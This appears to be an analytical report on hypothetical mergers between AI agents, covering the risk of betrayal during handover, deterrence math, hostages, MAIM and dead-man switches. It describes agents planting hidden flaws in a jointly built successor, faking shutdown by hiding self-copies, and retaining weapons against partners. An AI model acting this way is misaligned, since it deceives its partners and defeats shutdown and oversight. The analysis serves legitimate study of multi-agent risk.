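# Retained deterrents and dead-man switches as insurance during an AI merger

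## How two AI agents might merge, and when one could betray the other

In writing on advanced AI, a merger is when two or more agents replace themselves with a single successor that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals and receives everything they controlled. Some writers call this a values handshake. A merger could let agents with different goals stop spending resources on fighting, or on guarding against a fight. The handover is the weak point, because for some time an agent may have given up part of its strength without yet having a successor it can rely on, and the other agent may be able to take advantage.

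In a stock example, one agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. They have agreed to a compromise and are about to hand their factories, computers and weapons to a joint successor and shut themselves down. Each wonders whether to keep one weapon until the successor is safely in control. Without it, an agent may lose everything if its partner cheats, but keeping it makes the agent look rather like a cheat itself. The question is whether such a weapon could prevent betrayal without wrecking the merger.

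No AI systems merge in this sense today. Engineers do combine the weights of neural networks (the numbers that training adjusts) to get one model with the skills of several. They call this "model merging", but the models don't bargain with each other and have no resources to hand over. The literature on mergers between agents is theoretical, and much of it is on mailing lists and forums. No published work appears to analyse the retained weapon as a whole, so this report draws on neighbouring subjects, mainly game theory and the study of war.

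### Building a joint successor

The idea dates from July 2008, when the computer engineer Wei Dai compared AIs with corporations in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Two corporations that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they must pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation do not fully serve its owners.

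AIs might escape the agency costs by merging. Dai imagined two AIs creating a third that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, which score every outcome by how much an agent wants it. If the agents' functions are U_A and U_B and the agreed weight on the first is w, the successor tries to maximise w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B. The original AIs then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They need to check the successor only once, while they are building it, and Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. If so, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals.

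Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) identified a flaw in the plain weighted average. Suppose the paperclip agent scores 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the staple agent scores the same way for staples. They cannot both succeed, but both can fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or converting half the universe each. A successor that maximizes the sum of the two scores will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if the difference is slight. The agent with the worse chance can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It should agree only if the merger gives its own goal close to an even chance, which the successor could do by tossing a coin to choose the goal but not by adding the scores.

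Differing beliefs cause a similar problem. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would otherwise bring 2 units. Each AI is 90 percent sure of its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. Alone, each would expect 2.7 units from trying its guess, so it would go ahead. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45 percent chance, expects only 1.35 units from trying either, and leaves the safe alone. The agents may therefore have to write a more complicated compromise than an average into their successor, which would give each of them more to check.

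Tim Freeman, another SL4 contributor, proposed that an agent could prove what program it runs by consenting to be replaced. Agents A and B together watch a new machine being built and a known program being loaded into it. A then hands over its resources to the machine and shuts down. Dai pointed out that the procedure becomes a merger if B also hands over its resources and shuts down, and named it "secure joint construction". It enforces a bargain the agents have already made, but does not help them reach one.

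The method is meant to work without a court or any other trusted third party, as it would have to between the last two powerful agents. In the 2008 message, Dai also considered minds that rewrite themselves to share a combined goal instead of building something new, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process might stop before it produces a singleton, because once only two such groups remain, no third party is left to verify the change.

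### What a betrayer could do at each stage

Betrayal here means breaching the merger agreement by taking or withholding resources, or by corrupting the successor. Freeman and Dai described how the procedure should go but said less about how an agent might subvert it, so most of the attacks considered here are inferences from the procedure.

While the agents are still negotiating the compromise goal, a betrayer can exaggerate its strength to win a larger weight in that goal, or pretend to want a merger in order to learn where the other agent keeps its assets. At this stage the victim has lost only the information it disclosed, and it can still walk away or fight at full strength.

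The betrayer has a better opportunity while the successor is being built. It could plant a flaw in the successor's code or chips that only it knows how to exploit, let the merger finish on schedule, and use the flaw afterwards. Joint monitoring should catch crude attempts, but probably not careful ones. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of the ways AI systems could bind themselves to agreements, argues that even if an agent rebuilt itself so that others could read its workings, they would need considerable resources to make sure it had not secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. It also points out that agents differ in competence, and one may have blind spots that another can exploit. Both points apply to a jointly built successor. A victim that spots the flaw during construction can stop the work and keep its resources, but otherwise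 it will find out later or not at all.

The exposed interval, when one agent could gain by betraying another that can no longer fully defend itself, begins when resources start to move. The victim's danger depends on the successor. Suppose each agent starts with 100 units of military strength. The staple agent has transferred 60 to the successor when the paperclip agent, which has transferred nothing, attacks. If the successor is honest and can already use those 60 units, it fights beside the victim, and the betrayer still faces 100 units. If the successor cannot yet use them, the betrayer has 100 against 40. If the betrayer has corrupted the successor, the betrayer has 160 against 40.

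Dai proposed programming the successor with a fallback strategy in case an agent fails to hand over its resources. This protects the victim only if the successor is honest and ready to act. The agents could also transfer their resources visibly and in small instalments, so that little is at stake in each transfer. However, some assets cannot be divided, such as a single decisive weapon or a legal privilege granted by an outside party. Instalments also do not protect against a corrupted successor, which grows stronger with each transfer.

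The shutdown comes last. After it, a betrayed agent can no longer respond in person, and only what it set up in advance can act for it. A betrayer can fake its own shutdown by hiding a copy of itself on a distant machine. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call it a fundamental fact about software-based AI systems that they are easy to duplicate. The exposed interval ends when the successor has secure control and nobody retains the means to profit from a breach. That moment may be hard to recognise because a well-hidden flaw looks the same as no flaw.

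### The commitment problem

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of war to AI. Two parties dispute a pot of resources. War gives each a chance of winning the whole pot, but both lose resources by fighting. A bargain gives each a guaranteed share and destroys nothing, so some bargain is better for both. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose resources worth a fraction c of the pot, whoever wins. A then prefers any bargain that gives it more than p − c, and B prefers any bargain that gives A less than p + c. If p is 0.9 and c is 0.05, any division that gives A between 85 and 95 percent of the pot is better than war for both sides.

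The two agents may still fight, either because they disagree about who would win or because they cannot trust each other to keep to the terms. The second reason is called the commitment problem. According to Leskelä, standard theories of international relations, including Robert Powell's, treat the lack of reliable ways to commit to peace as the main reason nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely.

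Dai illustrated the point with a die. Countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with nine faces for A, and save the money. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from attacking anyway. B then stays independent only if it wins the roll and survives the war, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Agreeing to the roll has therefore raised B's chance of being taken over from 0.9 to 0.99.

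Dai did not put a value on the prize, so this example assumes it is worth $20 trillion to either side. Immediate war gives B $1 trillion on average (a 10% chance of $20 trillion, minus $1 trillion in fighting costs) and A $17 trillion. A die roll that both sides honour gives B $2 trillion on average and A $18 trillion, so both prefer it to war. But if A lost the roll, it could still expect to gain $17 trillion by attacking, so B has little reason to trust its promise not to. If A would ignore a losing roll, B can expect only $0.1 trillion from rolling. B therefore does better to fight at once, even though war costs the two countries a total of $2 trillion that neither wanted to spend.

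In another version, B surrenders without a fight in exchange for compensation for giving up its one-in-ten chance of winning. Once A holds B's territory, it can take back the compensation too.

A merger is meant to remove this difficulty. B does not have to rely on A's goodwill after the handover, because A will no longer exist and the successor's goals will include B's share. This is an improvement on a treaty, but only once the successor is in control. Until then, the commitment problem is as bad as before and may be worse. Goldstein, writing about AI systems whose capabilities grow quickly, argues that bargains are hard to keep when relative power is shifting, because each side can expect the terms to change later. In a merger, the agents cause this shift themselves by giving away the strength that made each of them worth bargaining with. A compromise decided by a coin toss makes the problem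 worse if the toss comes before the transfer is complete, because the loser is then in the same position as A after losing the die roll.

### Would AI agents merge at all?

Dai's scheme assumes that one can find, read and combine agents' goals. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a LessWrong post, questions this. If AIs have no explicit utility functions, suggesting that they merge them is not much better than suggesting it to humans. The post compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Leskelä similarly worries that AIs may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, because AI has advanced mostly by training in ever larger and more complex environments, and less by understanding how thinking works. AIs could even be worse than humans at showing that they are honest, since humans share an evolutionary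 history that adapted them to social life.

Dai replies that nobody has to write the utility function down. It would be enough to isolate the evaluating part of each network and build a successor that optimises a weighted average of the two outputs. If that part is too entangled with the rest of the network in most AIs, the AIs in which it can be separated cleanly will have an advantage because they can merge. This is speculative, and it assumes that the ability to merge outweighs any disadvantages of the tidier design. Leskelä allows for a slower version, in which early AI systems are poor at making commitments and later ones redesign themselves to be readable because readable agents get better deals.

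More broadly, the economist Robin Hanson finds it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination than humans, and notes that even agents with identical values may coordinate badly. Dai answered that differences in values account for most of the difficulty of coordination in practice. Dai also argued that developers can explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did, and that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating and will therefore win out. Evolution gives some grounds for caution, since organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it often do well. Dai replied that the cooperation in question comes with a mechanism that makes it mutual. But two merging agents lack a reliable mechanism of that kind during the exposed interval.

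The case for keeping a weapon depends on how far these doubts hold. A weapon could be useful when inspection is good enough to make a merger attractive but not good enough to make it safe. If the agents could inspect each other and their surroundings perfectly, they would hardly need one, because they would see a betrayal coming while they could still walk away. Without any ability to inspect each other, they would have no reason to trust a joint successor and would not start the merger.

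### Ways of keeping something back

A retained deterrent is a means of retaliation that an agent keeps during the merger to prevent the other party from betraying it. It could be a weapon aimed at the betrayer or a way to ruin the assets the betrayer hopes to seize. It can work only if the threat of retaliation makes betrayal not worth the risk, which depends on how much harm the retaliation would do and how likely it is to be carried out.

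The obvious way for a betrayer to avoid retaliation is to destroy the victim first. A dead-man switch is meant to defeat this tactic by acting automatically when its holder stops sending a sign of life. Leskelä thinks simple automatic mechanisms are well suited to destructive threats, since outsiders can sometimes see plainly what the mechanisms will do, but poorly suited to complex agreements, which they may be unable to represent. This limitation may be tolerable in a merger, because the complicated part of the bargain goes into the successor's goals and the device has to cover only the interval before the successor takes over.

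An agent can also reassure the other by giving it a hostage. In the economic sense, a hostage is something that the giver values but the holder does not, and that the giver loses by breaking the agreement. For example, the paperclip agent might give the only copy of its best paperclip designs to the staple agent, which has no use for them but could delete them.

Either agent could also give its weapon to someone or something else to hold, under agreed rules for releasing or destroying it. A retaliatory capability held this way is called an escrowed deterrent. Some proposed deals between humans and AIs already use escrow, though to hold a payment rather than a weapon. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes offering an AI a donation to a foundation that furthers its interests, in return for help making later AIs safe. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people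 could judge in retrospect whether the AI had cooperated.

An agent could use any of these arrangements for a worse purpose than the one it declares. An agent that keeps a weapon to punish betrayal could also use it to punish the other agent for refusing to renegotiate the terms. Hammond and colleagues list threats and extortion among the dangers that arise when AI agents can make commitments.

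## How strong a threat must be to prevent betrayal

A threat of retaliation prevents betrayal if the would-be betrayer expects to lose at least as much from retaliation as it would gain from betrayal. For example, suppose the paperclip agent and the staple agent each get 40 if they never merge and 50 if they complete the merger. If one betrays the other during the exposed interval, the betrayer gets 90 and the victim gets 0. These numbers, chosen arbitrarily, measure how much each agent values the outcome, and 0 means that it has lost everything.

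Merging gives the two agents a combined payoff of 100, compared with 80 if they stay apart and 90 if one betrays the other. But each agent would get 40 more by betraying its partner than by completing the merger.

### The deterrence condition

Let q be the probability that retaliation works, and D the loss that it then inflicts on the betrayer. A betrayer can expect 90 − qD on average, while an honest agent gets 50. Betrayal therefore does not pay if

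qD ≥ 90 − 50 = 40.

If retaliation were certain, a loss D of 40 would be enough. If the probability of retaliation, q, is 0.8, D must be 50, and if q is 0.5, D must be 80. A punishment that only cancels the betrayer's gain is therefore too small whenever it might fail. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, similarly recommends that parties to treaties on superintelligent AI publicly agree that the punishment for defecting will exceed the advantage gained.

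However, D has an upper limit. A betrayer that holds 90 can lose at most 90, so q must be at least 40/90, or about 0.44. If q is lower, no weapon is destructive enough to prevent betrayal. An agent could exceed this limit on D only by threatening something its partner considers worse than losing everything.

A probability of 0.44 is harder to reach than it may sound, because four steps must all succeed. The weapon must survive the betrayer's first move, the victim or its device must notice the betrayal, it must then act, and the attack must get through. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, q is about 0.66 and D must be about 61. At 80 percent each, q falls to 0.41 and no threat is sufficient. Deterrence depends on the betrayer's own estimates of these values, so a secret weapon deters it only if it suspects that one exists.

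The threat must also get stronger as the merger proceeds. Early on, when the victim has transferred little, a betrayer might end up with only 60. It would then gain 10 by cheating, and a threat with a q of 0.8 would need a D of 12.5. Later the gain rises to 40, which requires a D of 50 at the same q. By then the victim has given away resources that would have helped it retaliate, so the stronger threat is harder to make.

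### Why a victim would retaliate

Suppose the paperclip agent has cheated and holds 90, and the staple agent has a weapon that would reduce that by 50. Firing it would leave the paperclip agent with 40, but the staple agent would have 0 whether or not it fired. If the paperclip agent has left a few staple factories running, firing might leave the staple agent worse off. An agent that cares only about staples therefore has no reason to take revenge, and a paperclip agent that can work this out will treat q as 0. A threat of pure revenge is not part of what game theorists call a subgame perfect plan, in which every player would still want to carry out its part at each point where it might have to act.

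The economist David Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives a medieval example of a threat that failed to enforce a promise. During England's twelfth-century civil war, King Stephen attacked Newbury Castle, which the baron John Marshal held for Stephen's rival, Matilda. John promised to surrender if no relieving army came within three days, and gave Stephen his second son, William, as a hostage. He used the three days to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill William, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Killing William would not have won Stephen the castle, and Stephen, who had come to like the boy, spared him.

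Friedman suggests that Stephen might have done better if he had been the sort of person who carries out a threat even when doing so no longer serves any purpose, because John might then have kept his word. An AI agent could perhaps become that sort of agent by rewriting its own program. Its partner would have to be able to confirm the change, and Leskelä doubts whether AIs will be able to read one another. A merger adds another difficulty because both agents are supposed to shut down, and an agent that has stopped running can't act on any disposition.

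A dead-man switch avoids that problem because it fires without anyone having to decide. The agent makes its choice when it installs the switch, while the threat can still influence its partner. But the agent cannot reconsider later, even if it has good reason to.

### Deterrence is not insurance

A deterrent makes a loss less likely but doesn't compensate for it, whereas ordinary insurance compensates for a loss without changing its probability. Let b be the probability that an agent's partner will betray it after a merger. Without insurance, the agent's expected payoff from merging is 50(1 − b), which matches or exceeds the 40 it would get by staying apart only if b is at most 0.2. If it could recover 20 after a betrayal, it could accept a b of up to one third. If it could recover 40, merging would be at least as good on average as staying apart, whatever the value of b.

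A retained weapon is not insurance by this standard, because firing it produces no staples for the staple agent. A payout would have to come from somewhere else, such as a hidden factory that keeps making staples whatever happens. But hiding a factory means withholding a resource, which would itself breach the merger agreement. An outside party could promise to make some staples if the merger went wrong, but no such party would be available if the merging agents were the last two powerful ones.

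### Hostages and bonds

If the two agents have no court above them, they are contracting in a state of nature, to borrow from the title of Anthony Kronman's *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (1985). Economists have studied hostages as one way to make promises hold under such conditions. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes alone to pre-empt an advantage. Williamson argues that commitments generally serve efficiency, whereas pre-emptive investments are commonly antisocial. A retained weapon could be either. Weapons that both agents keep by agreement protect the merger much as an exchange of hostages would, but a weapon that only one agent keeps gives that agent an advantage.

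*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) uses a trust game to analyse hostages. One player, the trustor, decides whether to trust the other, the trustee, who can then honour or abuse that trust. In the running example, the trustor is the agent that hands over its resources first. It gets 40 if it refuses to merge, 50 if it merges and its partner is honest, and 0 if it merges and its partner cheats. Cheating would bring the partner 90 instead of 50, so a trustor that expects its partner to be selfish will refuse, and both get 40 when they could have had 50.

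Raub then adds an opening move in which the trustee can hand over a hostage, which it will lose if it abuses the trustor's trust. If the hostage is worth more to the trustee than its gain of 40 from cheating, the trustee will be honest and the trustor can safely trust it. This is the deterrence condition with q equal to 1, because the hostage is already in the holder's hands, whereas a weapon has to survive an attack and reach its target. A hostage worth slightly more than 40 can therefore deter as well as a weapon that would inflict a loss of 50 on the betrayer and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

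The holder must still be willing to destroy the hostage, and Stephen was not. One published set of notes on Williamson rejects the whole argument for this reason. According to the notes, the holder will execute the hostage if, and only if, that is its best move at the time, whatever it said beforehand.

A deposit that the holder can spend would solve this problem by giving the holder a selfish reason to seize it after a betrayal. The money would also act as insurance by covering some of the holder's loss. But the holder might be tempted to seize it even without a betrayal. Friedman imagines a buyer who orders rice for delivery in a month. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller has more reason to break the contract, keep the money and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son with the seller instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy. In the running example,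 if the staple agent gave its partner a spendable deposit of 10, the partner's gain from betrayal would rise from 40 to 50. At a q of 0.8, the staple agent would then need a D of 62.5 to deter betrayal.

In a fuller version of the model, Raub allows for accidents in which an honest trustee loses its hostage anyway. This limits how large a hostage the trustee will offer. Suppose each agent can offer a hostage that is separate from the payoffs in the example, and an honest agent would lose it by accident with probability e. If the hostage is worth K to its giver, an honest giver expects 50 − eK, which must be at least 40 for the merger to be worthwhile. A cheat gets 90 − K, which must be no more than an honest giver expects if the hostage is to deter cheating. When e is 0.1, K has to be between about 44 and 100. When e is 0.2, K has to be exactly 50. When e is higher than 0.2, any hostage large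 enough to deter cheating is too large for an honest agent to risk.

An agent that hands over a hostage also loses something even if it gets the hostage back. It cannot use the hostage in the meantime, and may have to pay someone to oversee the arrangement. Raub finds that these losses must be small compared with the gain from cooperating, which in the merger is only 10 for each agent. But if an honest agent would lose less by giving up a hostage than a dishonest one would, its willingness to do so is evidence that it is honest. For example, an agent that planned to fight its partner might need its weapon designs, and would be more reluctant to lend them out than an agent that planned to shut down.

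If neither side has a suitable hostage, they may be able to create one. Raub quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner could confess to an act that would expose them to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. Similarly, an AI agent could give its partner a way to disable the agent's own factories.

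Both sides also have to judge correctly what the hostage is worth to its giver. Friedman gives the example of the Norse myth of the wolf Fenrir, whom the gods want to tie up. Fenrir lets them try a new fetter on condition that the god Tyr puts his right hand in Fenrir's mouth, as a guarantee that they will free the wolf if he can't break it. The fetter holds, the gods refuse to release Fenrir, and he bites off the hand. Fenrir carried out his threat, so q was 1, but the threat didn't deter the gods because binding him was worth more to them than Tyr's hand. Stephen made the same mistake when he supposed that John Marshal would give up a castle to save William.

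AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. The paperclip agent might hand over, as a hostage, what it describes as the only copy of its best designs, which it says are worth 60. But software is easy to copy, as Hammond and colleagues point out, and if the agent has kept a copy, the hostage is worth nothing to it. Even if there is no other copy, the agent may have exaggerated the designs' value. If they are really worth 30, the hostage would not deter betrayal, because cheating would still bring the agent a net gain of 10.

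### Experiments on hostages and first strikes

Experimenters have tested parts of this theory on people playing for small sums of money. In *Hostages as a commitment device*, Raub and Keren (1993) tested a model of hostage posting in which both players could be tempted to cheat. According to Raub, their results and those of later experiments indicate that people trust and cooperate much more when a forfeited hostage would compensate its holder. In Raub's model, compensation is unnecessary if accidents are unlikely and the hostage is valuable enough to keep the other player honest, but people seem to want some insurance as well.

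In another experiment, 216 people could post hostages before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In some versions, posting a hostage and cooperating was an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by departing from it alone. People did this reliably only when it also met the maximin criterion, which favours the choice with the best worst case. Costs of posting discouraged them, but making the hostages productive had no effect on cooperation. The merger in the running example would fail the maximin test because its worst outcome is 0, while staying apart guarantees 40. Agents as cautious as these players would therefore want insurance that raises the worst outcome to at least 40.

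Players may cooperate more if they can make themselves vulnerable in steps. *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2017) reports an experiment in which players could choose how severely the other player could punish them. Some made themselves vulnerable in small increments that depended on what the other did, while others had to choose a level once and unconditionally. People learned to cooperate only if they had one of these options. Those who wanted to cooperate made themselves more vulnerable when they could do so gradually, and this led to more cooperation. Two merging agents could likewise exchange hostages a few at a time before transferring anything irreplaceable.

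In other experiments, one player can disable the other. In the first-strike game from *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all its earnings, earns much less from then on, and cannot strike back. The attacker makes no money from the attack. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that fear led up to 80 percent of players to strike. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), an experiment with 176 people, also found that fear led to costly first strikes and spite did not.

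These results suggest that the deterrence condition is too lenient, because it assumes that an honest agent is sure to get 50. Suppose the agent thinks its partner will betray it with probability b, and that it can prevent this by betraying the partner first. Honesty is then worth only 50(1 − b), so a threat has to satisfy qD ≥ 40 + 50b. If q is 0.8, the minimum D rises from 50 to about 56 when b is 0.1, and to 62.5 when b is 0.2. Before the exposed interval, an agent this worried could decline to merge, but afterwards it may no longer have that choice.

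Abbink, Dong and Huang changed the first-strike game to allow retaliation. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia, who played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. It disabled the player with fewer rockets, or both players if they had the same number. A disabled player lost all lottery earnings so far and 90 percent of any later ones. Rockets and strikes cost money and earned none, so players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought either.

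In the basic version, 13 of the 29 pairs ended in a strike. None of these strikes took place while the players had equal numbers of rockets, when an attacker would have destroyed itself too. In 12 pairs both players bought a rocket every round, so neither ever got ahead and neither attacked. In the other 17, one player gained a lead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. In a version that gave one player half a rocket at the start, so that the two could never be equal, 21 of 30 pairs ended in a strike. (When players could not see each other's rockets, only 3 of 29 did.)

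The experiment supports the idea that certain, ruinous retaliation deters attack. It also suggests that people will attack once the danger of retaliation disappears, even if they gain nothing by it. This is worrying for a merger, in which one agent may be temporarily weaker and the stronger one has 40 to gain. When asked why they bought rockets, 82 percent of buyers in the basic and hidden versions mentioned insurance or security, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to disable the other player. "Insurance" here meant being strong enough to survive an attack, not receiving a payout.

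Another version kept the half-rocket advantage but let the players bargain over AU$7 each round, as long as neither had struck. A player struck in only 7 of the 26 pairs. A merger can discourage betrayal in a similar way if it is valuable enough. If completing it were worth 60 to each agent instead of 50, an agent would gain only 30 by betraying the other. With q at 0.8, a D of 37.5 would be enough to prevent that.

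The size of the shift in power matters too. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had a rising power make two offers to a declining one, which could accept or fight each time. Between the offers, the rising power's chance of winning a war increased. Fewer wars occurred when the increase was smaller or when the rising power could commit itself. This favours merging in small instalments where possible.

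We don't know how far this applies to AI agents. The students earned about AU$31.50 each for an hour's play, and nobody's survival was at stake. AIs may also lack some human motives. Raub notes that people may see the offer of a hostage as a kindness and return it by trusting the giver, so even a hostage of little value may work. An agent that wanted only paperclips would not react this way. It might also lack the anger that makes people take revenge even when it harms them, and would then need a device or a special disposition to make its threats credible.

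Unlike the students, such agents might not attack out of fear when they had nothing to gain. Abbink and colleagues think "super-rational" players might achieve peace without arms if they were sufficiently sure of each other's rationality, but warn that even a slight doubt could lead rational players to behave very differently. Two AIs that cannot fully inspect each other would have such doubts.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

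*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a prominent proposal for deterrence between states, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI. It calls this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could start covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities. The hope is that states would foresee this and hold back from building superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

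*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. States would act when they saw a dangerous project, before anyone had attacked them. This largely avoids the problem of pointless revenge, because a state that stops a rival's project protects itself, whereas a retained weapon that fires after the victim has lost everything does not protect the victim. In a merger, the equivalent of pre-emption would be to halt construction after finding a flaw in the successor.

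David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, tested MAIM against deterrence theory in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 MIRI essay that expresses his own views. He sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line that triggers a response. The other side must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring side must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The other four require the deterring side to have a credible ability and a credible will to act, the threatened harm to exceed the possible gain, and the other side to respond to costs and benefits. Abecassis concludes that MAIM is unlikely to be effective or stable.

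One of the main objections to MAIM is that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and they spread their hardware over many sites. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which prevents the offender from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the offender worse off even if it succeeds. If denial is unreliable, MAIM would have to depend on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and punishment is more likely to escalate.

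The running example shows why denial has to be so reliable. Suppose that a victim could sometimes undo a betrayal, leaving the betrayer with 50 instead of 90. If this worked 80 percent of the time, the betrayer would still expect 58, so the victim could deter the betrayal only if the betrayer also lost at least 8 by making the attempt. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, make a similar objection to MAIM. They argue that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. In the example, this spending would count towards the loss of 8 needed for deterrence. It is hard to judge whether the spending would be large enough when the prize might be world domination.

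Monitoring is another weak point. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as a red line. Abecassis replies that this might leave too little time to react, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The proposal is also circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They add that deterrence can work with vague red lines, as it has with cyberattacks on the American power grid.

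It helps that merging agents can agree in advance on a schedule of transfers, which gives them clear red lines, and that both watch the successor being built. Small breaches would still be hard to deter. If the paperclip agent took slightly more than its share, getting 55 and leaving the staple agent 45, the staple agent would still be better off than without a merger and would hardly want to respond with a weapon that might wreck everything. A threat strong enough to prevent total betrayal may therefore do little to prevent small thefts.

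*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A merging agent that could no longer halt the successor quietly would similarly have to choose between doing nothing and using its most destructive weapon.

It might also find that the weapon no longer works. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would have to be to make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. The threshold is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the probability that the strike destroys the victim's weapons in time, I is the cost of the strike and D is the harm from retaliation. This agrees with the deterrence condition if D is the loss compared with peace. With a q of 0.8, π is 0.2. Retaliation that costs the betrayer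 50 leaves it with 40, which is 10 less than an honest partner has, so D is 10. If the strike costs nothing, the threshold is 40, which is what the betrayer would gain.

The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, lacks this safeguard because the winner, if it could control its AI, would dominate in every domain and leave the loser unable to strike back. In a merger, the betrayed agent could be just as helpless if the betrayer has corrupted a successor that is already much more capable than either agent. To deter betrayal, the staple agent would need a 0.8 probability of inflicting a loss of 50 on the paperclip agent. It would not need to defeat the successor, but it would have to keep its weapon out of the successor's reach.

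## How a dead-man switch decides to fire, and how it misfires

The deterrence condition accounts for the possibility that retaliation fails after a betrayal, but not that it happens without one. A dead-man switch can make either mistake. If it fires without a betrayal during a merger, it could ruin two honest agents just as they were about to succeed.

*Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* (Schneier, 2013) describes two long-standing uses for dead-man switches. Some keep people safe by stopping a machine when its operator's hand goes slack, and others protect their owners from enemies. A safety switch can fire on the slightest doubt because stopping a machine does little harm, but retaliation can't be undone, so a switch that triggers it needs much stronger evidence.

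### The parts of a switch

The holder of a dead-man switch regularly sends a sign of life. One of Schneier's readers described a version used by the KGB, the Soviet security service, in which a spy posted a coded message to a trusted partner at regular intervals. If a message failed to arrive, the partner opened a package of documents and acted on its contents.

A message that never changed would be useless, since a betrayer could record it, destroy the holder and keep sending it. The holder could instead use a secret key to answer a new question each time. A correct answer shows that somebody has the key, but not that the holder is free. A betrayer might steal an AI agent's key, or copy the whole agent and make the copy answer. Another reader suggested a duress signal, which looks normal to a captor but warns the recipient. A person can keep such a signal secret, but an AI agent that has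 opened its workings to its partner before a merger may not be able to.

The timeout is how long the device waits after the signals stop. Suppose the holder sends a signal every minute, and each has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. A device that reacts to three missed signals in a row will raise a false alarm about once every 700 days. If it waits for five, the average gap between false alarms is about 19,000 years. These figures assume that losses are independent, but one severed cable could block hundreds of signals in a row. A timeout of several hours would leave time to repair the cable, but it would also give a betrayer that long to find the weapon.

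Silence alone is weak evidence of betrayal, so a careful holder would add confirming conditions, such as explosions at its factories. If the device detects these conditions, it acts, for example by attacking, releasing a secret, or destroying assets that the betrayer hopes to seize. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews with Cold War planners, a Soviet general says his side planned to blow up its own missile silos if a conventional attack threatened to overrun them.

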